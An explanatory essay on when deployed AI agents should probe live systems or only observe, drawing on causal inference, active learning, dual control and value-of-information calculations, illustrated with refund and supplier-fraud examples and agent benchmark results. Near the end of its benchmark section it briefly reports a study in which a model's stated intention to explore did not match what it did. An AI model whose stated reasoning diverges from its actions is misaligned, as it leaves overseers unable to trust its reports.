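# When Deployed AI Agents Should Probe Their Environment and When They Should Only Observe

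## What counts as observing and what counts as probing

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, calling other software, sending messages or moving money. Its *principal* is the user or operator on whose behalf it acts. During a task, an agent often lacks a fact it needs, and it can either look for the fact or try something and see what happens. *Passive observation* is learning from information that already exists or will arrive anyway, without acting on the thing studied, for example by reading a manual or searching old records. A *probe* is an action the agent takes mainly to see how a system or person responds. Probes matter most on a *live system*, one in real use, where actions have real consequences. Engineers build test copies of systems so that the same actions can be tried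 without those consequences.

The definition of a probe needs the word "mainly" because the same action can serve two purposes. *Learning looks different from doing*, a psychology preprint, gives the example of someone pressing on a door, either to open it or only to find out whether it is locked. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) classifies actions by their primary function. Pragmatic actions bring the agent physically closer to its goal, while epistemic actions uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out mentally. Its evidence comes from Tetris players, who sometimes slide a falling piece to the edge of the screen and back. The player may learn something from this that is worth more than the lost time. Epistemic actions are a wider category than probes, since they include tying a string round a finger as a reminder, but the test of main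 function also applies to probes.

Actions on live systems can seldom be undone so cleanly. An agent that sends a transfer and then reverses it leaves two entries in a ledger, and may also incur a fee or trigger a fraud filter. A *side effect* is a change that an action causes but that is not part of its purpose. An agent's *footprint* is everything its activity leaves behind or uses up, including changed data, load on the system, access gained and other people's time.

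A probe can also reveal something about the agent's interest, knowledge or plans to another party. This information is the probe's *tip-off*. Croom and Firestone (2023) showed volunteers videos of people shaking a box to find out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. The volunteers could tell which goal a person had just by watching the shaking, even when the contents were identical. An agent's purpose may be easier or harder to read from a server log than from human movement, but a one-cent refund is easy to recognize as a probe.

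### One question, six ways to answer it

Suppose an agent working for a shop has to find out whether a payment interface accepts refunds. The interface is the set of commands the shop's software sends to a payment company, the provider, to move money. The agent has at least six options.

| Way of finding out | What it touches or uses up | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | Almost nothing: one page request | The page may be out of date |
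| Read the shop's past logs | Stored records | Perhaps nobody has ever tried a refund |
| Ask the user | The user's time and attention | The user may be guessing |
| Call a test copy | A system with no real money in it | The copy may differ from the live system |
| Send a small real refund | A customer's balance, the ledger, perhaps a fee | A large refund may meet other rules |
| Email the provider | Staff time, and the provider learns of the shop's interest | The reply may concern another version |

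Reading the documentation and the logs is passive observation. The other four actions, including the question to the user, are probes by the definition above, but they differ greatly in what they disturb. They also can't be ranked simply from mild to severe. For example, the email changes nobody's balance, but it may reveal more than the small refund, which could go unnoticed among thousands of others.

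Internet engineers make a similar distinction when they measure network performance. *Active and Passive Metrics and Methods (with Hybrid Types In-Between)* (Morton, 2016) defines a passive method as one that relies solely on traffic that would be there anyway, without adding, changing or removing any of it. An active method generates its own traffic to take measurements. Adding a measurement field to ordinary traffic falls in between, and Morton treats the whole range as a continuum. Active methods range from extremely sparse, randomised test packets to a stream that fills the network's capacity. Even a passive method can load the network when it sends its results to a collector. *Active, Passive, and Hybrid Metrics and Methods* (Fioccola, 2026), a work in progress meant to replace Morton's memo, leaves the definitions unchanged.

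Probing and observing can both underestimate a network's throughput. Test traffic can reduce the throughput it is meant to measure, and observation can give too low a figure if the computers being watched never sent enough traffic to reach the network's limit.

Three more terms concern the choice among such options. The *value of information* is how much better the agent can expect a decision to turn out if it learns a given fact first. The agent has to weigh this against the probe's downsides. *Scope* covers the systems, data and actions that the principal has both authorised and is entitled to authorise. For example, a shop may let its agent send refunds from the shop's own account, but it isn't entitled to approve a stress test of the provider's servers. *Escalation* is the move to a more intrusive way of finding out after a less intrusive one has failed, as when the documentation doesn't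 cover refunds and the agent tests a real one.

A less intrusive method can fail simply because the agent overlooks information it has already seen, so an agent that decides to probe may already have read the answer. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in environments where they could discover complete solutions to the task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, a benchmark built on everyday apps, the agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but they exploited it in fewer than 7%.

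### Seeing and doing

But an agent can't learn everything by reading, however carefully it reads. The obvious case is when nobody has tried something. If no customer has ever asked for a refund, the logs contain nothing about refunds. Even plentiful records can leave some facts unknown, for a subtler reason that the theory of causal inference explains.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes seeing, which concerns the probability of an outcome y given that someone has observed x, written P(y | x), from doing, which concerns the probability of y if someone sets x, written P(y | do(x)). *Causal Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a value that arose in the normal way also carries information about its causes, whereas an intervention overrides those causes. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, gives the example of a shop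 considering doubling its price. The shop cannot predict the result from sales data alone, because customers may react to the new price in ways that the old data never captured.

The refund logs can present the same difficulty. Suppose every past request with a receipt number succeeded and every request without one failed. The interface may require the number. Or the provider may ignore the number and accept any request made within thirty days of purchase, while the shop's clerks include numbers on all requests for recent purchases and on none for older ones. Both explanations predict the same records, so another ten thousand log entries would not distinguish them. A single request for a recent purchase, sent without its number, would. It would fail if the interface requires the number and succeed if only the date matters.

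*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs two models that produce the same records, which suggest that a treatment has no effect. Half the patients get the treatment, half recover, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the records. In the first model, the treatment does nothing, and two independent coin flips decide who gets it and who recovers. In the second, patients get the treatment when two hidden coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also make patients recover if their first coin is tails and their second is heads, but the records never show this because patients whose coins differ go untreated. If everyone were given the treatment, the recovery rate would be 3/4 under the second model and still 1/2 under the first.

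Records can also make a harmful action look helpful. In another of their examples, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, yet survival would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. Doctors in the example prescribe the drug mostly based on a symptom that only naturally resistant patients show, so most of those who take it would have done well without it.

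Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any set of causal mechanisms, there is another that produces the same observational records but responds differently to some intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite version, closer to an agent's position, in which rival models fit the same history. It measures how far one must move from what has been observed to tell the models apart.

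An agent can sometimes answer a causal question without probing if it makes assumptions about how the system works. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that much of their field consists of finding out which assumptions suffice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probabilities alone determine the causal structure if the variables come in a known time order, every combination of values can occur, there are no hidden common causes, and two technical conditions hold. Timestamped logs supply the time order, but the other requirements are harder to meet. The receipt example fails because one combination, a recent purchase without a number, never occurs.

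When an agent has to intervene, its choice of intervention matters a good deal. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) considers three variables that rise and fall together, linked in a chain that could run forwards, run backwards or spread outwards from the middle. Suppose these are retries, delays and errors on a payment service, in that order. If each link has strength *b*, setting the delay to a value *a* shifts the averages of retries and errors by (0, *ba*) if the chain runs forwards, (*ba*, 0) if it runs backwards and (*ba*, *ba*) if delays drive both. This one experiment distinguishes all three possibilities, whereas changing only the retries would show whether the chain runs forwards but would not distinguish the other two. However, setting the delay means slowing down real customers' payments, so the most informative intervention need not be the least disruptive.

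### Letting the learner choose its questions

Probing's second advantage is speed. Machine-learning researchers study this advantage under the name of active learning. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes a passive learner as working from randomly drawn examples with their correct answers, or labels, attached, and an active learner as choosing which labels to collect as it goes.

Suppose an agent needs to find, to within 10, the largest single transfer a payment service will accept. The limit is between 0 and 1,000. The agent tries 500. If the transfer goes through, the limit is at least 500 and the agent tries 750; if not, it tries 250. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so seven attempts narrow it to 1,000/2⁷, or about 7.8.

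If the agent instead sends nothing and reads records of past transfers, with amounts spread randomly over the same range, the limit must lie between the largest accepted amount and the smallest rejected one. With *n* records, the nearest amount on each side of the limit is on average about 1,000/(*n* + 1) away, so the expected gap between the two is about 2,000/(*n* + 1). The agent needs about 200 records to reduce that gap to 10.

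Active learning's advantage over passive learning grows with the precision required. To find a threshold with error at most ε, a passive learner needs a number of labels that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, while an active learner needs a number that grows only with log(1/ε). Equivalently, *Activized Learning* (2011) reports that log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels can replace *m* random ones, so 11 can replace 1,024.

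In each of the seven attempts, however, the agent tries to move real money. If the true limit is 730, it tries 500, 750, 625, 687.50, 718.75, 734.38 and 726.56. Five of these transfers go through, moving about 3,258 in total, and the other two leave rejections in the provider's logs. Learning theorists count the labels that a learner requests, and they count each label equally, whether an annotator ticks a box or a bank moves money. The 200 old transfers, by contrast, have already happened for unrelated reasons. But they must cover the right range. If customers never send more than 600, the logs will not show a limit of 730, however long they grow. The fast search also has a weakness, because the theory assumes answers without noise. After the fifth attempt the agent has sent more than 2,500, and a daily cap could cause a rejection that looks the same as one caused by the limit it is trying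 to find.

### Acting and learning at the same time

Often the probe is part of the real work rather than a separate step before it. Suppose a shop's agent can route a payment through a familiar provider with a known fee or a new one whose fee it doesn't know. Either choice makes the payment, but the agent exploits what it already knows if it uses the familiar provider and explores if it uses the new one. How much it should explore depends heavily on how many payments are still to come, since a lower fee discovered on the last payment can't be used again.

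Control engineers met the problem when steering machines and chemical plants. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process has two jobs at once, and he called this dual control. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises the jobs as directing the process towards its objective and perturbing it to learn about it.

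Controlling a system and learning about it can interfere with each other, as a small example shows. A quantity *x* is at 10 and should be at 0. A push *u* changes *x* to *x* + *bu* plus some noise. The strength *b* is unknown, with a best estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A controller that treats the estimate as certain applies *u* = −10/0.5 = −20, which sends *x* to about −40 if *b* is really 2.5. A cautious controller minimises the expected squared error at the next step, which gives *u* = −10 × 0.5/(0.5² + 2²), or about −1.2. As the uncertainty grows, this push shrinks towards zero. But *b* affects *x* only through the product *bu*, so a controller that barely pushes learns little about *b* and remains uncertain. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes both failures, including the cautious controller that never learns or acts at all.

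Good dual control avoids both, partly by timing its probes. In a simulation in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), the controller stays inactive for three steps because exploration is not yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input for a single step and quickly learns the unknown parameters. In some systems, probing has no benefit. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* recounts that Bar-Shalom and Tse identified these as the systems where the uncertainty left after each measurement does not depend on what the controller has done. An agent is in much the same position when it is waiting for a bank statement that will arrive tomorrow whatever it does.

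Language-model agents make this trade-off too. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) studied five models in a game-like world where they could move, scan, measure or interact. The models generally gathered information early, then moved and interacted in more targeted ways, though some scanned and measured far more at the start than others. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) explicitly separates exploration from the task. Its Explore-then-Act method puts the agent in an environment without a task and has it summarize what it finds, such as what actions require and where they fail. The method then adds this summary to the agent's instructions when the real task begins.

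That is a sensible procedure in a simulator, where a reset wipes out every failed experiment. A bad transfer spoils one episode out of thousands, nobody receives the money, and the lesson improves every later attempt. An agent working on a live payment service has no reset. It may face the question only once, so the answer would help with few later decisions, and part of the burden of finding out falls on customers and provider staff who gain nothing from the answer. Exploring without a task would also mean changing real accounts for no purpose that the principal had set. Exploration habits that served an agent well in training can therefore serve it poorly in deployment, even when the interface looks exactly the same.

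## Deciding whether a probe is worth its cost

An agent that can't reset a live system has to judge before probing whether the answer is worth the trouble. Decision theorists developed a way to quantify this in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies their method to language-model agents that can question a user before acting.

The agent starts with a probability b(θ) for each state θ that the world might be in. Each available action *a* has a utility U(θ, *a*), a number for how good its result would be in that state. The calculation then takes four steps:

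1. Find the action with the highest expected utility under present beliefs. Its value is V₀ = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, *a*), where the sum runs over all states.
2. For each answer *y* that the probe might return, update the probabilities to b(θ | *y*) and find the best action again. Its value is V(*y*) = maxₐ Σ b(θ | *y*) U(θ, *a*).
3. Average these values, weighting each by the probability of its answer. This gives V₁ = Σ p(*y*) V(*y*).
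4. Subtract. The value of information is V₁ − V₀.

If the same action is best whatever the answer, V₁ equals V₀ and the probe is worth nothing, however interesting the answer might be.

With perfect information, the agent knows the state and can pick the best action for it, so the value of perfect information is Σ b(θ) maxₐ U(θ, *a*) − V₀. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from the value of a particular study, which yields a limited sample and leaves some doubt. They subtract the study's cost from its value to get an expected net benefit. Most probes resemble such a study because they give imperfect evidence about one unknown.

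A probe on a live system has more to subtract:

Net value = expected value of information − direct cost − expected harm from side effects − expected loss from tip-off.

All four terms need a common unit, such as pounds. Economic theory often makes the same simplification. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), for example, measures information costs in the same units as utility and treats them as additive.

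Leaving aside what the probe uses up, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, spell out two of its conditions. Looking must use up no money, time or opportunities, and it must not affect anything that the success of a later action depends on.

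A probe can break both conditions. A test refund costs something, and it might also trigger a fraud filter that blocks the real refund an hour later. The agent then has to calculate V(*y*) for the world as it is after the probe. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where the same problem arises because competitors may change in response to someone's experiments.

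### A supplier changes its bank details

Suppose an agent has to pay £20,000 to a supplier whose latest invoice gives a new bank account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice. This and similar scams cost UK businesses £83.3 million in 2023, according to Ulster Bank's *Why are call backs so important in fighting fraud*. The agent estimates a 5% chance of fraud and assumes it can't recover a payment to a fraudster. That assumption is realistic for the payment systems studied in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), on which agents already spend money without a human in the loop and cannot reverse a payment once it settles.

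Paying at once has an expected loss of £1,000 (5% of £20,000). Holding the payment costs £300 in late fees and lost discounts, whether or not the account is genuine. Without further information, the agent should hold the payment.

It could also spend £20 on a call to the supplier, using the number already on file. Suppose for now that the call is fully reliable.

| Option | Cost if the account is genuine (95%) | Cost if it is fraudulent (5%) | Expected cost |
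|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | £0 | £20,000 | £1,000 |
| Hold the payment | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Call, then pay or hold | £0, plus £20 for the call | £300, plus £20 for the call | £15, plus £20 for the call |

The call cuts the expected cost of the decision from £300 to £15, so the information is worth £285. The call costs £20, which leaves a net gain of £265. All of this gain comes from paying genuine accounts on time, and none from catching fraud, because the agent would have held the payment anyway if it hadn't called.

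Real calls are less reliable. Suppose the person who answers the phone confirms one in ten fraudulent accounts and disowns one in fifty genuine ones. The agent then hears a confirmation with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.936. After a confirmation, the chance of fraud is 0.005/0.936, or about 0.5%. The expected loss from paying is then about £107, less than the £300 cost of holding, so the agent pays after a confirmation and holds after a denial. The expected cost is 0.005 × £20,000 + 0.064 × £300 = £119.20, so the call is worth £180.80, or £160.80 after its own cost. If the person never disowned a genuine account, the call would be worth its £20 cost unless it missed more than about 27% of frauds.

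A £1 test payment would not help the agent detect fraud, because it would go through whether the account belongs to the supplier or a fraudster. The probability of fraud would still be 5% afterwards and the agent would still hold the £20,000, so the value of information is zero. The test payment would also let the account's owner know that more money is coming. It could catch a mistyped account number, but the agent has no reason to think it made that mistake.

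Calling the number printed on the new invoice has the same defect, since a fraudster would answer and confirm. Bank of Scotland's *Invoice scams* warns businesses never to use a phone number from an email or invoice for this reason. The bank also checks whether the payee's name matches the account number when a customer pays online. That check can give the agent evidence, because a match is less likely if the account belongs to a stranger.

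Whether an agent should probe depends on the stakes and the cost of the probe, as well as on how unsure the agent is. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal, while each question cost the same. Their value-of-information agent kept asking questions about the medical case for several rounds after an agent using a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, consider an agent that decides how many tools, such as database lookups, it should have for a task. They show that when the only choice is whether to add one more tool, the agent should add it only if the expected gain in task value, divided by the tool's cost, reaches a set threshold. Ranking tools by relevance alone can therefore pick the wrong ones when their costs differ. On a customer-service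 benchmark, their method cut the number of tools from 7 to 4.4 on average, with comparable task success.

### Waiting for the answer to arrive

The agent may not need to probe if the information will arrive anyway. Suppose the supplier posts a monthly statement showing its bank details, the next one arrives tomorrow, and it is as reliable as the call. If a day's delay costs £10, waiting has an expected cost of £10 + £15 = £25, compared with £35 for calling. Waiting also disturbs nobody and reveals nothing. If a day's delay costs £30, however, calling is cheaper.

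Economists call the benefit of waiting before an irreversible step quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by the delay. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Henry. It applies when there is uncertainty, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more, as with the £20,000 payment.

An agent that only compares acting now with probing now therefore ignores the possibility that the next piece of evidence will settle the matter without a probe. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this point about agents that can pay to hand a question to someone else. Waiting doesn't change the agent's belief on average. Here its estimate of the chance of fraud will fall to zero with probability 95% and rise to one with probability 5%, which averages to the 5% it started with. Waiting helps because the agent can act differently in the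 two cases.

Waiting is safest when the agent can still find out another way later. If the statement has only an 80% chance of arriving tomorrow, the agent can still call when it doesn't come. The expected cost is then £10 + 0.2 × £20 + £15 = £29, which is still less than the cost of calling today. But suppose the supplier's office closes tonight for a fortnight. The agent would then have to hold the payment if the statement didn't arrive. This raises the expected cost of waiting to £10 + 0.8 × £15 + 0.2 × £300 = £82, so the agent should call today.

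Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study this situation, in which information improves while some options expire. They compare the expected gain from choosing after new information arrives, rather than before, with an upper limit on the loss from delaying any option that will remain available. If the limit is no greater than the gain, an optimal decision for now is among the expiring options, which include moving on to the next stage, and the lasting options can wait. If the limit is greater than the gain, the agent has to compare the lasting options one by one.

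Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated buyer with two suppliers. The cheaper supplier stopped taking orders before a new demand forecast came out, while the more expensive one kept taking them afterward without changing its price. A learning program that could order from the more expensive supplier only after the forecast did better than one that could order from either supplier at any time. Liu and colleagues then added a surcharge on orders placed after the forecast. When the surcharge exceeded about 0.54 per unit, the best policy sometimes required ordering from the more expensive supplier before the forecast as well.

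*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar result for choices between noisy alternatives. Delay is best when the alternatives are hard to tell apart and waiting does fairly little harm. For example, aircraft collision-avoidance systems can do best by waiting until the other aircraft's path is clearer before advising a climb or descent.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) treats a stored route to an authorised source as an option to ask later, worth keeping if the expected benefit of using it exceeds the cost of keeping it. The supplier's old phone number is such a route. It costs almost nothing to store, and the £20 call would be impossible without it.

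### How well language-model agents make the trade-off

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether language-model agents gather information when it is worthwhile and stop when it isn't. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on three tasks. In each task, the agent could gather information or commit to an answer, and each information-gathering step multiplied its final reward by a factor of at most 1. The Calibrate-Then-Act method gives the agent explicit estimates of the relevant probabilities and lets it reason about what to do.

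The simplest task was a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize worth 1. The agent could guess right away or check a box first, which multiplied the prize by γ. Because the reward after checking is at most γ, the best policy is to guess immediately if the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. Over 100 puzzles, the agent followed this policy 23% of the time when it wasn't given the probabilities and 94% of the time when it was. Having the probabilities raised its average reward from 0.476 to 0.625, while the best policy averaged 0.649.

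Part of that jump is unsurprising, because an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can't reliably follow a policy that depends on them. A more telling comparison is with an agent that had the probabilities but had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which followed the best policy in only 20% of cases. In one puzzle, the probabilities were 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ was 0.2. The agent checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then correctly guessed the third, but the two checks had cut the prize to 0.04. Guessing the 68% box immediately would have earned 0.68 on average.

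The second task used 1,000 questions about little-known facts. The agent could answer from memory or search first, at a cost that varied by question. Always searching gave 57.8% correct answers, compared with 22.6% for never searching, but scored slightly lower after costs (0.213 against 0.226). An agent that chose when to search scored 0.283, and 0.293 when Ding and colleagues also gave it an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory. They produced the estimate by asking the model how confident it was and correcting that confidence using past results, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

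In the third task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked. Ding and colleagues trained one agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions earn. It always ran a test before its first attempt at running the code, even when attempts cost little. They trained another agent the same way but gave it estimates of the format, which a small separate model had made from the file's name. This agent adjusted its behaviour to the costs and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent. The improvement was statistically significant when an attempt cost no more than a test, but not when it cost more.

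The estimates helped greatly in the puzzle and modestly in the two more realistic tasks. In all three, an unnecessary check lowered only the agent's own score.

Ding and colleagues mostly found agents that checked too much, but other experiments have found the opposite. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two partners over 50 rounds. They tended to settle on one partner, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and stay with it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports too little exploration both when information was valuable and when an occasional re-check would have been enough.

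In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) found both too much and too little re-testing in one experiment. Five models each had 60 noisy measurements, which they could use to try new simulated laboratory candidates or re-test promising ones. On an artificial set of candidates, three models used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on re-tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose a winner based on a single reading. A general instruction to probe less would therefore help some agents and harm others.

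A developer also cannot rely on an agent's stated intentions. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the intention to explore that a model expressed in its written reasoning did not correspond to how much information it gained. The intention matched its behaviour more closely when the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty, which supports the Calibrate-Then-Act approach.

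### When the probabilities are guesses

The calculation may give false confidence, because nobody knows that the chance of fraud is 5%. The agent made the figure up or took it from records of other companies' invoices. The file-reading task shows this danger. When Ding and colleagues replaced good estimates with confidently wrong ones, the agent's reward fell to 0.203, below the 0.259 that the trained agent earned with no estimates.

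But often the agent only needs to know whether any plausible figure would change its decision. In the supplier case, paying at once is better than holding the payment if the chance of fraud is below 1.5% (£300/£20,000), and holding is better above that. The net value of a fully reliable £20 call varies as follows:

| Chance of fraud | Best action without a call | Net value of the call |
|---|---|---|
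| 0.05% | Pay | −£10.15 |
| 1% | Pay | £177 |
| 1.5% | Either | £275.50 |
| 5% | Hold | £265 |
| 50% | Hold | £130 |
| 95% | Hold | −£5 |

The call is worth making if the chance of fraud is anywhere between about 0.1% and 93%. An agent that can't tell whether the chance is 2% or 20% can still be sure that a reliable call is worthwhile.

The value of perfect information is also the most a probe could be worth. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, a study of medical trials, treats it as an upper bound on the value of a new trial. In the supplier example, the value of perfect information peaks at £295.50, when the chance of fraud is 1.5%. The agent can therefore reject a £400 investigation without estimating the chance of fraud or the quality of the investigation.

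These checks can mislead if the agent varies only one guess at a time. Jackson and colleagues warn that this common practice ignores the uncertainty in the other guesses. Suppose the chance of fraud is 20%, not 5%, and the call misses one fraud in ten but never wrongly rejects a genuine account. Each change alone leaves the call worthwhile, but together they make it worthless. Even after a confirmation, the chance of fraud would be 2.4%, so the agent would still hold the payment. It would need a more reliable source before it could pay.

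The agent could instead use a range of probabilities. This reflects what it knows more accurately, but *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under existing decision theories for them. The agent therefore needs a further rule for cases where one end of the range favours the probe and the other doesn't. On a live system, a cautious rule would be to probe only if the net value is positive across the whole plausible range.

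### Costs that fall on other people

Another objection is that the agent may count only the costs that it or its principal pays. Suppose that, instead of calling, the agent emails all 30 people it has dealt with at the supplier, and that their replies are as reliable as the call. The emails cost the agent almost nothing, so it would prefer them to the £20 call. But if each person spends five minutes on the message, the supplier loses two and a half hours of staff time. At £20 an hour, that time costs £50, so the call is the better choice.

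The formula can handle this if its terms cover everyone the probe affects. Dong and colleagues count the user's time and effort against each question, although the users in their experiments were the people the agent was trying to help. On a larger scale, the UK government's *The Green Book* (2022), a guide to judging public spending and policies, recommends cost-benefit analysis for society as a whole, with checks on who gains, who loses, and which effects analysts can't quantify.

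When the agent can't estimate a harm in money, it can work out how large the harm would have to be to reverse the decision. The harm from calling the supplier would have to exceed £265, and ten minutes of a clerk's time costs far less. A probe with a net value of only £3 would be much harder to defend, since almost any overlooked inconvenience could outweigh it.

Even a calculation that includes every cost and benefit can let a gain to the principal outweigh a loss to a stranger. A probe that saves the principal £285 at a cost of £200 to a customer has a positive net value, but that doesn't entitle the agent to impose the loss. Whether the probe is within the agent's scope is a separate question, however valuable the information.

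### When a fixed rule does better

Banks give their business customers a rule for checking payment details instead of asking them to calculate the value of a phone call. Triodos Bank's *Invoice fraud* tells them to check new payment details with the supplier "every time", using the phone number they already have or the one on the supplier's website. Financial Fraud Action UK, a body that campaigned against payment fraud, gave similar advice about contact details on file. Such a rule works for large payments because, as the sensitivity table shows, the answer is the same for nearly every plausible chance of fraud, so a new calculation would rarely change it.

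The fixed rule also protects the agent from being misled about the chance of fraud, because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. Much of what the agent knows about the invoice comes from the invoice itself and the email it arrived with, and a fraudster may have written both. If a convincing message lowers the estimate to 0.05%, the call appears to be worth only £9.85, and an agent relying on the calculation skips it. If the true chance is still 5%, that agent has accepted an expected loss of £1,000 to save £20.

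Simple rules sometimes do better in experiments. Dong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game to compare their calculation with the best of several simpler, tuned methods. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the calculation scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. At 0.10, the calculation scored 1.38, while an agent that asked until it was 50% confident scored 2.28. At 0.20, the calculation scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. When the penalty is high, an agent that slightly overestimates the value of asking can do worse than one that never asks.

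In the laboratory simulation by Karim and Keon, a scripted rule re-tested its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and used its remaining measurements on similar new ones. On the artificial candidates, the rule's final choice had an average true value of 7.87, while the five models' averages ranged from 7.62 to 7.76. This comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Karim and Keon picked the number of re-tests that worked best after the runs. The best version used 24% of its measurements on re-tests with the artificial candidates but only about 1% with data from two real proteins. On one of the proteins, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the rule, 6.36 against 6.09, though that lead is uncertain.

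A fixed rule can fail outside the conditions that justified it. If a £100 invoice has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, paying it without checking has an expected loss of £5, so a £20 call to verify the invoice costs more than it would save on average. A business could therefore exempt small invoices from the rule. But a fraudster who learned of the limit could send invoices just below it, and the chance of fraud on those invoices would rise above 5%.

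## Estimating what a probe does to systems and people

An agent has to work out a probe's side effects before it can subtract them from the value of the probe's answer. This is hard because many side effects come from actions that look like plain reading.

Every request takes up some of a server's capacity, and many services also limit how many requests each customer can make. Suppose a payment provider allows a shop 1,000 requests an hour. If the shop's agent uses 950 of them to explore the interface, only 50 are left for shoppers' payments that hour, and the provider will refuse any beyond that. A slow database search can also delay other work, because some databases lock the records a program is reading, and anyone who wants to change those records has to wait.

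A probe can also trigger a message or hide one. If an agent creates a calendar event to test its access and deletes it a second later, everyone on the guest list may get an invitation and a cancellation. If the agent opens an unread email in its user's inbox, the email program marks the email as read, and the user may never notice it.

Other probes change data or accounts. A test order under an invented name counts towards the month's sales until someone removes it, and the stock system may reorder the item. Some data services charge for each lookup. A lender's full credit check stays on the applicant's file and can temporarily lower their score. An agent that tries an old password to see whether it still works may use up the last allowed attempt and lock the owner out of the account.

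Reversing a probe does not always reverse its effects. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that an agent negotiating for its user can't learn how the other side will react without making an offer. If a supplier starts work because of the offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo that work.

An agent may not know whether its probe changed anything. Suppose it sends a small refund and the connection drops before the provider confirms. Sending the refund again may pay the customer twice, and reversing it may take back money that never arrived. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the agent has no generally safe way to recover unless the provider helps, for example by showing the status of each refund or by ignoring repeated requests.

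### Why "read-only" is not a guarantee

HTTP, the rules by which browsers and other programs communicate with web servers, has an official category of "safe" requests, which should change nothing. It classes GET requests, which fetch a page, as safe and POST requests, which submit something, as unsafe. The software consultancy thoughtbot quotes the definition from an earlier version of the standard, which describes safe requests as "essentially read-only". The sender neither asks for nor expects any change on the server, and reasonable use should cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) keeps the category in the current version.

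But the definition covers only what the sender asks for. The server may still do something else, even something harmful, and the standard doesn't hold the sender accountable for it. That may be a fair way to divide blame between a browser and a server, but it doesn't help an agent predict what a request will do. Opening a link in an email may confirm a booking, and clicking an advertisement may charge the advertiser, although both usually send GET requests. An agent that knows what a link will do is still responsible for the effect, whatever the request type.

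Agents' tools carry similar labels. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer an agent a list of tools, each with a description. The server can also label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. In Model Context Protocol (2026), a post about these labels, the standard's maintainers stress that the labels are only hints. A server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. If a tool has no labels, the software using it is supposed to assume the worst, but not all software does so strictly.

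Missing labels are common. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov checked 98,291 tools for labels by asking servers for their tool lists, without calling any of the tools. They found that 26% had no labels. One publisher, which labels all its tools, supplied 45% of the total, and excluding it raises the unlabelled share to 47%. Even a correct label leaves out much of what an agent needs to know before probing, such as whether it can cancel the action or check afterwards what happened.

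### Checking what a tool really does

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tools' descriptions with their code. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and 17,030 of the tools had descriptions. A language model judged each tool twice, once by answering whether the description matched the code and once by looking for mismatches, and a further round settled any disagreement. This process flagged 1,907 tools, about 10% of those collected, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. The rest concerned the tool's function, most often a described feature that the code lacked.

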